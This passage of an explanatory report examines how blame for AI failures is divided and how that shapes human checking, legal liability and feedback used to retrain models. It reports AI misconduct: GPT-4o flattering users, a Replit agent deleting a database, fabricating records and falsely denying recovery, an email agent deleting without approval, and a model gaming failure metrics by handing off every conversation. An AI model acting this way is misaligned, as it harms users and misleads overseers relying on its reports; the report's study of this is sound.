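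The method also depends on people saying that they blame the system. If the alleged figures in the UnitedHealth case are right, almost none of the patients with a valid complaint appealed. The sales assistant who blames her own wording would also be missing from the data, because the company would have no complaint from her to sort.

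## How does the division of blame change how carefully people check AI?

A person who expects to be blamed for an AI system's mistake has a reason to look for it before it causes damage. That reason is weaker if most of the blame will go elsewhere. But blame can improve the work only if checking can reveal the mistake and the person is free to act on it. Experiments have tested parts of this process, but rarely all of it.

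### A simple model of checking

The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers. An overseer who cares only about their own expected costs checks an AI system's work when

s × L × (p₀ − p₁) > c

Here *s* is the overseer's share of the blame, *L* is the loss if the work fails, p₀ is the chance of failure without a check, p₁ is the chance of failure with one, and *c* is the time and effort the overseer puts into the check.

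Suppose a failure would cost $100,000, and a check that takes $500 worth of the overseer's time lowers the chance of failure from 2% to 0.5%. The check then prevents an average loss of $1,500. If the overseer's share of the loss matches their share of the blame, checking is worth their time only when they bear more than a third of the blame. An overseer with half the blame would check to avoid $750 of expected loss, but one with a quarter would avoid only $375 and wouldn't check.

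The check is worth three times its cost in both cases, so dividing the blame can stop people from making a check that would benefit everyone. If four overseers share the blame equally, each bears a quarter of it, so none of them checks.

More blame gives an overseer no more reason to check if checking cannot lower the risk. If the chance of failure is 2% with or without a check, p₀ − p₁ is zero, and so is the left side of the formula, whatever the overseer's share. If a check lowers the chance only to 1.8%, it saves $200 on average, so even an overseer who takes all the blame would not spend $500 on it. A check by the wholesaler's sales assistant would have done little to lower the risk because she could see only a tidy customer list.

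In the model, being blamed means paying for part of the loss. Real blame may be a reprimand or a lost job, which can matter to the overseer much more or much less than such a payment. The model also leaves out other reasons people check work, such as pride or concern for customers. It assumes that the overseer's share of the blame stays the same whatever they decide, which is often untrue when they disagree with an AI system.

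### Does accountability make people more careful?

The most direct tests of the model's main idea come from research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other information. This bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it.

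*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people showed less automation bias when researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding professional pilots accountable made no significant difference during simulated flights in highly automated cockpits. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation, however, double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

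The researchers looked for that link after the experiment, and it is only a correlation. Careful pilots may be the kind of people who feel accountable. The results may differ because airline pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter can add little to their sense of accountability.

Skitka's report for NASA, in *Automation*, shows how large the bias can be. Eighty students did simulated flight tasks, and half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave wrong instructions six times, and students followed them 3.9 times on average. Those who felt that the aid let them "off-load" responsibility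 made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, 144 students monitored gauges alone or in pairs. Adding a second person did not reduce errors, and neither did telling students that they must verify the aid's advice or showing the word "Verify" on the screen. Only explaining the two kinds of error helped. It lowered commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but did not reduce omission errors. Requiring students to check therefore helped less than teaching them what to look for, which fits the model, in which a check must be able to lower the risk.

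Holding people accountable may matter most when their automated decision aid is poor. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a test in which 52 students had to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

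Rewards can also increase care. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), dynamic incentives reduced people's overreliance on AI advice, but static incentives led people to game the system for the reward instead of improving their decisions. Blame could have the same weakness if overseers try to avoid it by looking careful instead of checking the AI's work carefully.

### When managers review an "AI employee"

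Companies can change how responsible people feel by changing what they call the AI system, even if everyone's duties stay the same. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisational or work charts.

The researchers then gave the managers five job descriptions or budget documents that contained errors, and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Managers in the same field got the same documents, but the supposed author was either an AI tool that the manager had used, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. Both employees reported directly to the manager. The analysis covers 813 managers.

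On average, calling the AI system an employee instead of a tool made no significant difference to any of the main results. The differences appeared only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their charts. In this group, the "AI employee" label had these effects, according to a preliminary draft from March 2026:

- The share of errors that managers caught fell from 37% to about 30%.
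- The share of accountability that managers assigned to themselves fell from 51% to about 42%, while the AI system's share rose from 19% to about 27%.
- The proportion who asked for another reviewer, when an unnecessary request would cost them money, rose from 50% to about 72%.

Some summaries leave out this condition. The consulting firm BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, an article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues based on the experiment, reports 18% fewer errors found and a 9-point drop in personal accountability as if they applied to managers in general. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, written for an MIT research initiative, and HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers the July version of the paper, both report that the differences were mostly insignificant outside the subgroup. Both give the decline in errors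 found as 16%, but in the draft that figure refers to a score that also penalises managers for flagging things that were not errors.

If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to this subgroup, it had only about 60 managers for each supposed author. The difference between their drop in personal accountability and the result in other companies was statistically significant only by a lenient standard (p < 0.1). Companies also chose whether to list AI agents, so these managers may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. But company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern.

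The draft has some evidence that managers checked less carefully because they felt less accountable. The table shows how each label changed managers' share of accountability and their review score, compared with the "AI tool" label.

| Company lists AI agents? | Supposed author | Manager's accountability | Review score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | AI employee | −9 points | −7 points |
| Yes | Human employee | +6 points | +5 points |
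| No | AI employee | +0.5 points | +1.5 points |
| No | Human employee | −6 points | −1 point |

Accountability and review quality moved in the same direction in all four rows, although several differences are small enough to be due to chance. But managers divided the accountability after reviewing the documents, so some who had done a poor job may have played down their own part. The researchers also varied the label rather than the blame itself.

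In the model, the drop in accountability may be too small to explain much. With the numbers used earlier, if a manager's share fell from 51% to 42%, the expected loss avoided by checking would fall from $765 to $630. The manager would still spend $500 to check. Only managers whose checking costs were between $630 and $765 would stop.

Wiles told HCAMag that managers who asked for another reviewer were "kicking it down the road", but some may have known that they had missed errors. The experiment paid managers to ask for help if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and the average manager fell below that threshold. In the draft, managers in the subgroup were also right more often about whether to ask for help when they thought ALEX-3 had written the documents. A second reviewer would still help only if that person checked more carefully than the first.

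The 9-point drop comes from comparing two descriptions of an AI system, so these findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Nyilasy and colleagues, whose participants took more responsibility beside an AI teammate than beside a human one. One manager, describing an agent named Kevin, told the researchers that when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. Wiles points out that people normally blame themselves for an error they make in a spreadsheet, but might not if the company called the spreadsheet Steve.

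### When disagreeing is riskier than deferring

Blame can also depend on whether the overseer agreed with the AI system. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The share of jurors who sided with the patient depended on what the AI system had found:

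| AI system's result | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI system in the story | 56% |
| AI system also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI system also missed it, and jurors knew how often its "normal" results were wrong | About 33% |
| AI system found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

A radiologist who misses something after overruling a correct AI system faces more legal risk than one who misses the same thing without AI.

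This gives radiologists a reason to defer even when they think the AI system is wrong. Grayson Baird, who worked on the research, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Suppose the AI system flags a scan, and the radiologist looks carefully and believes there is only a 1% chance of a bleed. If she overrules it and is wrong, a jury would probably find against her. If she orders another scan that proves unnecessary, she is unlikely to be sued, and the patient bears most of the worry, lost time and expense.

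In the model, deference raises p₁, the chance of failure with a check. The radiologist may still examine every scan, but she cannot correct the AI system's false alarms if she is afraid to act on what she sees. More blame could then make checking less useful. But the same fear protects the patient when the AI system is right and she is wrong.

A small experiment tested whether radiologists behave this way. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. The researchers invented the AI results and made 12 of them wrong. In some sessions they told the radiologists that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would not.

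| | No AI | Wrong AI result, not kept on file | Wrong AI result, kept on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients sent for an unnecessary scan | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Cancers missed | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

A permanent record made the radiologists follow false alarms slightly more often. The difference in missed cancers between the two AI conditions could be due to chance. The wrong results had a much larger effect than the record, so the radiologists probably deferred mostly because they trusted the AI system rather than because they feared blame. Drawing a box around the suspicious area, which gave the radiologists something specific to check, lowered the rate of missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%. The analysis covered only five radiologists, none of whom faced a real lawsuit.

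Jurors penalise some disagreements with an AI system but not others. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) analysed judgments from 2,808 people about a cancer patient who was harmed by her chemotherapy. The doctor had either accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on the dose. When the system recommended the standard dose, Americans rated accepting the advice as more reasonable than rejecting it (5.5 versus 4.7 on a seven-point scale). When it recommended an unusual dose, they rated the two choices about the same (5.2 and 5.0).

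German doctors showed a similar pattern, which matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The pressure to defer may therefore be strongest when the AI system agrees with normal practice. A doctor who rejects the standard dose departs from both the AI system and usual treatment, so the lower rating does not show how much of the penalty comes from disagreeing with the AI.

Hospitals can reduce the penalty by changing how radiologists work. In an experiment described by Penn State, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI system had found. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan only once, after seeing the AI result, compared with 53% when she read it both before and after.

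The second reading made the radiologist look more careful, but she still missed the bleed. A rule that rewards two readings could improve checks, because the radiologist has to form her own opinion before seeing the AI result. It could also lead radiologists to take a quick second look mainly to have it on record. According to AJMC (2026), a medical news site, it is unknown whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI system misses something.

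Telling jurors about an AI system's error rate has a similar drawback. It makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who disagrees with the AI, which should make radiologists defer to it less. But in the brain-bleed case it also lowered liability from 50% to about 33% when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed. If radiologists expected this, they would have less reason to look for what the AI had missed.

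The fear may also fade with experience. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* describes radiologists in Britain's National Health Service who worried about liability before their department introduced software to prioritise chest X-rays. Some were wary of disagreeing with the software at first, but they soon became comfortable overriding it because they also had the patient's history and earlier images. The interviews covered only one system and do not show how often the radiologists overrode it.

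### Workers who must defend an AI system's decisions

Many workers have less power than a radiologist to overrule an AI system. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. They found three arrangements:

- In healthcare, the AI system was an assistant. It made suggestions, and doctors made the final decision and answered for it.
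- In finance, it was an arbiter. It approved or rejected loans, and bank staff had to explain the result to customers.
- In management, it acted like a manager. It assigned shifts or recommended whom to hire, and workers had to justify any departure from what it proposed.

Lee and colleagues call the bank workers "explainers-of-record" because they had to answer for decisions they did not make. One loan officer had two customers who were friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and rejected the other, and all he could say was sorry. Two other bankers described customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical costs or a natural disaster. They thought the system had missed this context, but they had little opportunity to add it or change the result.

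In the model, these workers share the accountability but can do almost nothing to make a bad decision less likely. A banker could study every rejection and still have to deliver the same answer, so blaming him more would not improve the loan decisions.

The managers' problem was closer to the radiologists'. A recruiting director said that once the AI system made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Managers didn't have to explain agreeing with it, so those with doubts could avoid trouble by keeping quiet. Fast-food workers, by contrast, followed an automated schedule for a while after an inspection, then went back to doing what they preferred.

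The interviews show how workers experience these arrangements, but not how carefully they check or how many errors they miss. The roles also overlap with the industries, so some of the differences may come from banking or medicine rather than from the position of the AI system. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) summarises a longer field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. It found that where workers could not keep learning from the people to whom they explained AI decisions, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI system's answer.

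### Should every AI agent have a named owner?

A common proposal is to make one person answerable for each AI agent. Wiles and colleagues recommend this for companies that treat agents as staff. *MIT Sloan Management Review* and BCG gave similar advice in September 2026 after consulting 29 experts. Of those experts, 72% agreed that responsible governance would fail if it treated agents as autonomous decision makers. The recommendations from *MIT Sloan Management Review* and BCG, which SmarterArticles quotes, include "Name a human accountable for every decision."

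Naming one owner could help. In the model's earlier example, nobody checks if four people each expect a quarter of the blame. If one person expects all of it, that person can avoid $1,500 of expected loss by spending $500 on checking. A named owner also gives colleagues someone to tell when they notice a problem. Many companies seem to lack such an owner. In 2026, the standards organisation BSI found limited evidence that organisations consistently have clear owners for their AI.

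The objection is that the owner may not control the agent. SmarterArticles argues that a company could use the rule to pass blame to the nearest employee, who did not design the system, cannot fully inspect it and has little power to stop it. Naming that employee as the owner would make them a moral crumple zone. Companies may also find it much easier to write a name on a form than to give the person more time, better logs or the right to switch the agent off.

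Faas and colleagues describe a dilemma in restricting an overseer's choices. A company may prevent accidents by blocking actions that the overseer could get wrong, but the overseer then has less influence over the outcome and, in extreme cases, becomes a scapegoat. If the company wants a person there mainly to carry responsibility, these restrictions remove much of the reason for holding that person responsible.

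The same MIT and BCG recommendations partly answer this objection because they also include governing the whole system, including the developers who built it and the company that deploys it. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the owner has a duty to check and the company keeps the blame for anything the owner could not have changed, but they conflict if the company stops investigating once it has named the owner.

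European law will take a similar approach to high-risk AI systems once its postponed duties apply. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and that deployers must assign the oversight to people with the necessary skills. But only developers must help overseers become aware of automation bias, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. Skitka's students made fewer commission errors after learning about the bias, so giving deployers the same duty may be useful.

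It is also unclear whether naming an owner is enough to make that person feel responsible. The managers who reviewed ALEX-3's work were already something like its owners, since the instructions described ALEX-3 as their direct report. Even so, managers whose companies had AI agents on their organization charts shifted some accountability to the AI system. None of these experiments compared agents with a named owner to agents without one.

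Experts disagree about whether companies should stop treating agents like employees. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating them more like staff, with defined roles, regular evaluation and humans who remain responsible for oversight. Kropp and colleagues differ from Fuller mainly on the comparison with employees, since they also want people to keep checking the work. The experiment supports caution about the comparison, but it tested only the effect of giving an agent a name and a place on the organization chart, not the clear duties and evaluations that Fuller proposes.

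At the wholesaler, the sales assistant would have been a poor choice of owner because she could neither see what the agent planned to delete nor change its permissions. The technician could do both. But if his manager had ordered him to keep the approval step off, making him the owner would have given him more blame without making the customer's warranty any safer.

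## How does mistaken blame affect the feedback used to correct AI systems?

People try to prevent a repeat of an AI failure by changing whatever they blame for it. At the wholesaler, the developer could train the model to be more cautious about deleting, the technician could switch the approvals back on, or the sales assistant could word her next request more precisely. If they blame the wrong thing, they may change a part that was working and leave the faulty part as it was.

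### Four ways to correct a system

Users can rate an answer, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or pick the better of two answers. Developers collect these choices as preference data and use them in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model answers a prompt, the developer scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The other three channels for feedback are bug reports, changes to the settings, and changes to the user's own requests.

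| Channel | Who makes the correction | What changes | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and preference data | Developer | The model | Bad decisions by the model |
| Bug reports | Engineers at the developer or deployer | The software around the model | A broken tool or connection |
| Edits to instructions or permissions | Configurer | The settings | A missing rule or too much access |
| Reworded requests | User | The next request | An unclear request |

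A correction may achieve nothing if it addresses the wrong cause. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting her messages in bulk. Her request was already clear, so rewording it would not have helped, and someone had to fix how the agent stored instructions instead.

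Some corrections can partly substitute for others. The wholesaler's technician could forbid the agent to delete any customer with a valid warranty, even if the underlying weakness is in the model's judgment. That would protect the wholesaler's customers, but not those of other companies that use the same model.

### What 65 bad ratings would teach a model

Suppose an AI system fails 100 times, and each failure has a single cause. The model causes 50 failures, the configuration 30 and the user's request 20. Users see the output but not the settings, so they often blame the AI for configuration faults too. They are less likely to rate it badly when they suspect that their own request was the problem. With invented rates, the result might look like this:

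| Cause | Failures | Share rated badly | Bad ratings | No bad rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Configuration | 30 | 70% | 21 | 9 |
| User's request | 20 | 20% | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | | 65 | 35 |

Of the 65 bad ratings, 40 (62%) were for failures the model caused. That is only slightly better than the 50% expected from picking failures at random, since the model caused half of them.

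The ratings would not become more accurate if users blamed the AI more. If users gave a bad rating after every failure, every failure the AI caused would get one, but only 50% of the bad ratings would be for those failures. If users instead excused the AI more often, and gave a bad rating after only 40% of the failures it caused, those failures would account for 20 of 45 bad ratings, or 44%.

The 25 bad ratings given for failures with other causes could train the model to behave badly. Suppose nobody has connected a customer-service agent to the shipping database. If the agent tells a customer that it cannot see the delivery date, the customer gives it a thumbs-down. If it guesses "Thursday", the customer gives it a thumbs-up, because they rate the answer before Thursday comes. Training on these ratings would reward guessing. The technician who could connect the database may never see the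 complaints, in which case the same failures will continue.

The 10 unrated model faults have a different effect, because a user who thinks she asked badly doesn't rate the wrong answer down. At best, the developer gets no feedback that would prompt a correction. If the developer treats the missing rating as satisfaction, training will make similar answers more likely.

Collecting more ratings would not solve either problem. Careless clicks tend to cancel out over thousands of users, but hardly any users can see the settings, so their mistakes about configuration all bias the ratings in the same direction.

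Real rates would depend on the product, and the blame experiments do not provide them. In the bank experiments, people accepted more responsibility when working alongside an AI system than alongside a colleague. This suggests one reason why users might not give a rating when the model is at fault, although the participants never rated a product.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

OpenAI has described a case in which user ratings seem to have misled training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

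The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal in training. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard test results looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

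In terms of the invented example, the flattering answers were model faults that users did not rate badly. The person who enjoys an answer also rates it, and an impulsive decision may not turn out badly until weeks later. The case is therefore evidence about missing blame and doesn't show what happens when users blame a model for someone else's configuration. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

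To correct the problem, OpenAI first edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, late on Sunday 27 April. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help with harm that users eventually notice and trace to the model. It would help less when someone quits her job after an encouraging chat and blames only herself.

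### Players who changed the wrong decision

People can also choose the wrong correction when they change how they use an AI system. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* describes an experiment in which 26 people each played six rounds of a naval battle game. Every minute, for up to seven minutes, they decided how many of their five aircraft should defend their own carrier and how many should attack the enemy's. One AI adviser advised on defence and another on attack. Each result followed a series of linked decisions, so a player who lost could not easily tell which decision was responsible.

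Defence timing mattered most. Players tended to score higher when they launched defenders late and a few at a time, whereas the defence adviser favoured sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. Attack timing had less effect, yet players who kept the same defence after a bad game often switched from an early attack to a late one. They were more likely to keep their attack timing after a good game.

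The researchers suggest that players connected losing with too little defence, so they held back aircraft they would otherwise have used to attack. Holding aircraft back left the more important decision unchanged, even though it looks sensible. Some players did change their defence after losing, but often not to the timing that worked best.

The researchers inferred from this pattern of play that people blamed the wrong adviser. After each game, they asked players whether either adviser had given a completely wrong suggestion, but they did not analyse the answers for this study. A player who delayed the attack may have been trying something new. The "best" defence was only the one that scored highest in these games. Because nobody played a version with immediate feedback on each decision, the experiment cannot show that delayed feedback caused the mistakes.

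Comparable evidence on more ordinary corrections seems to be missing, including data on how often people reword a request that was already clear or send a bug report about a tool that was working.

### Finding the faulty step in a log

Engineers can trace a failure to the component, setting or step that produced it, instead of relying on whom users blame. This is called failure attribution. One way to do it is to read the log, the record of each message and action, and look for where the work first went wrong. Long logs take hours to read, so researchers are trying to automate this.

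The newest methods are good at finding errors that researchers planted, but much worse at finding those that occur naturally. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to pick out the faulty step. The program chose the exact step in 91% of 6,257 failures with a planted error, but in only 27% and 37% of cases in two sets of natural failures.

The planted errors come from a benchmark (a standard test) called Who&When Pro. Its makers injected one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). They know what caused each failure, which is rarely true of natural failures. However, a planted error may read differently from the text around it.

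Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found strong signs that planted errors can be detected from clues within a single step. In two of the benchmark's agent systems, a simple program found 95% to 100% of the planted errors by reading the agent's reasoning one step at a time, so it could not have noticed that a step contradicted an earlier one. On another benchmark, a similar program found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, which could read everything up to that point, found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones.

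Duan's program also scores each step separately by its words. It still found 87% of the planted errors when the researchers masked the words that carried most of the content, so part of its 91% may come from the same kind of clue. The results on natural failures better indicate how it would perform in practice.

Even so, attribution has improved since *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original Who&When benchmark. It contains 184 natural failures by 127 teams of AI agents, in which one agent might browse the web while another writes code. Zhang and colleagues defined a decisive error as an error that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run had several, they chose the earliest. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

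On the same benchmark, the method in *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) found the step at fault in 54% of failures by automatically assembled teams and 31% of failures by a team that people had designed. It examines how each agent uses the information it receives, because the agent that delivers a wrong answer may only be repeating another agent's error. In one run, code correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer.

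People also find the task hard. Zhang's three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 failures, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators agreed almost perfectly on runs that averaged 29 steps, but less well on coding runs that averaged 120 steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that allows more than one defensible answer for the same failure.

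These benchmarks have a more basic limitation as a remedy for mistaken blame, because they mostly test whether a failure can be traced to a particular agent and step, so the answer is always something an agent did. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs and excluded 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure, but those are the cases in which blaming the agent would be a mistake. The review *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 runs in which faults outside the individual models, namely poor coordination and flawed system design, were as harmful as the models' own errors.

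### Replaying the task with one thing changed

A log records what happened, but not what would have happened under other conditions. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that nobody can separate a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished log. They want researchers to restore the system to a point before the failure, change one thing the agent sees, and let it continue.

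The same idea would work for settings. An engineer at the wholesaler could copy the old customer list and repeat the task with the approvals on, then with a more precise request, then with a different model. She would need to run each version several times, because an agent may act differently on each attempt. If each change saved the records, the settings, the request and the model all had causal responsibility. The wholesaler could not use the replay to decide who was to blame, but could still learn which corrections would work.

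An accurate replay can be hard to produce. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. When they restored a state five times, the copies behaved identically to one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. Because the test involved no AI model, it shows that replays can be inaccurate but not how often they would lead engineers to the wrong cause.

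A food-delivery company already sorts failures by cause before it trains its model. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a customer-service agent at Keeta, part of the Chinese company Meituan. Another company's AI model inspects the agent's conversations around the clock. A low satisfaction score can make a conversation look suspicious, but it isn't enough to establish a fault. Where possible, the system replays a confirmed failure and varies the model, the instructions and the tools separately. The company then handles each cause differently:

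- If the model made a bad decision, the failure becomes training material.
- If the instructions were wrong or ambiguous, the people in charge of them rewrite them.
- If a tool or the surrounding software failed, engineers repair it.
- If the inspection itself was wrong, the company discards its verdict.

When the cause remains unclear, the system records it as unknown. Jiang and colleagues want to avoid teaching the model to work around a broken tool, for example by inventing ratings when the database is disconnected.

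Over five rounds of training, confirmed failures in a fixed set of simulated conversations fell from 6.4% to 2.0%. Customer satisfaction started 4.6 percentage points below that of the model Keeta wanted to replace and rose to about the same level. These results are encouraging, but the company also changed the surrounding software during this period, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the system identified the right cause. They acknowledge that its mistakes carry over into training.

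Training can make a model worse even when failures are correctly blamed on it. In one test, the researchers took about 280 failures that the system had traced to the model and paired each mistake with a corrected response. They then used preference training to reward the corrected responses over the mistakes. The model learned to hand customers to a human in its first reply, and its pass rate on simulated cases fell from 95% to 15%. Its rate of confirmed failures was only 1.9%, because a model that hands over every difficult conversation has few chances to make a mistake. A company that tracked only mistakes could have taken this for an improvement. A different training method, which used the same corrections but kept the model closer to its usual behaviour, avoided the collapse in the pass rate.

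### When the agent explains its own failure

Most users will never read a log or run a replay. They are more likely to ask the agent what went wrong, and its answer may mislead them.

According to Huang, the Replit agent that deleted a founder's database erased 1,206 records about executives and made up 4,000 user records. When the founder asked whether he could recover the data, the agent wrongly told him that he could not. If he had believed it, he might have blamed the lack of a backup and given up on data that still existed.

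An agent's account of its work can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose an agent cannot find a file it needs, continues without it and does not tell the user. The user sees only poor work. She may give the model a low rating or rewrite a good request, when she only needed to supply the file.

A company can test an agent without relying on what the agent says it did. In the simulated conversations that Jiang and colleagues describe, a refund counts only if the simulated system carried it out, whatever the agent told the customer. An ordinary user may have no record to check the agent's claims against.

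### Which links have been measured?

Mistaken blame can spoil a correction only if several things happen in turn, and researchers have studied some of them far more than others.

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The same failure can draw different blame, depending on how people see the parties | Measured in many experiments, mostly with invented stories |
| Blame changes how users rate an AI system | Inferred |
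| Ratings change how a model behaves | An intended effect of training; OpenAI blames them in part for the GPT-4o update, but changed other things too |
| People correct the wrong thing after a failure | Measured in one game with 26 players; the blame behind their choices is inferred |
| Automated methods find the faulty step | Measured; much less reliable for natural failures than for planted ones |
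| Engineers can separate faults of the model, the configuration and the request | One company tries to separate most of these, but has not published its accuracy |
| More accurate blame leads to better systems | Inferred, with some support from Keeta's results |

Researchers could test the effect of mistaken blame directly by planting known faults in the model, the settings and the requests, then recording whom users blame and how they rate the AI. They could train one copy of the model on all the ratings and another only on ratings of failures the model caused. If the second copy were no better, mistaken blame would matter less for training than the invented example suggests.
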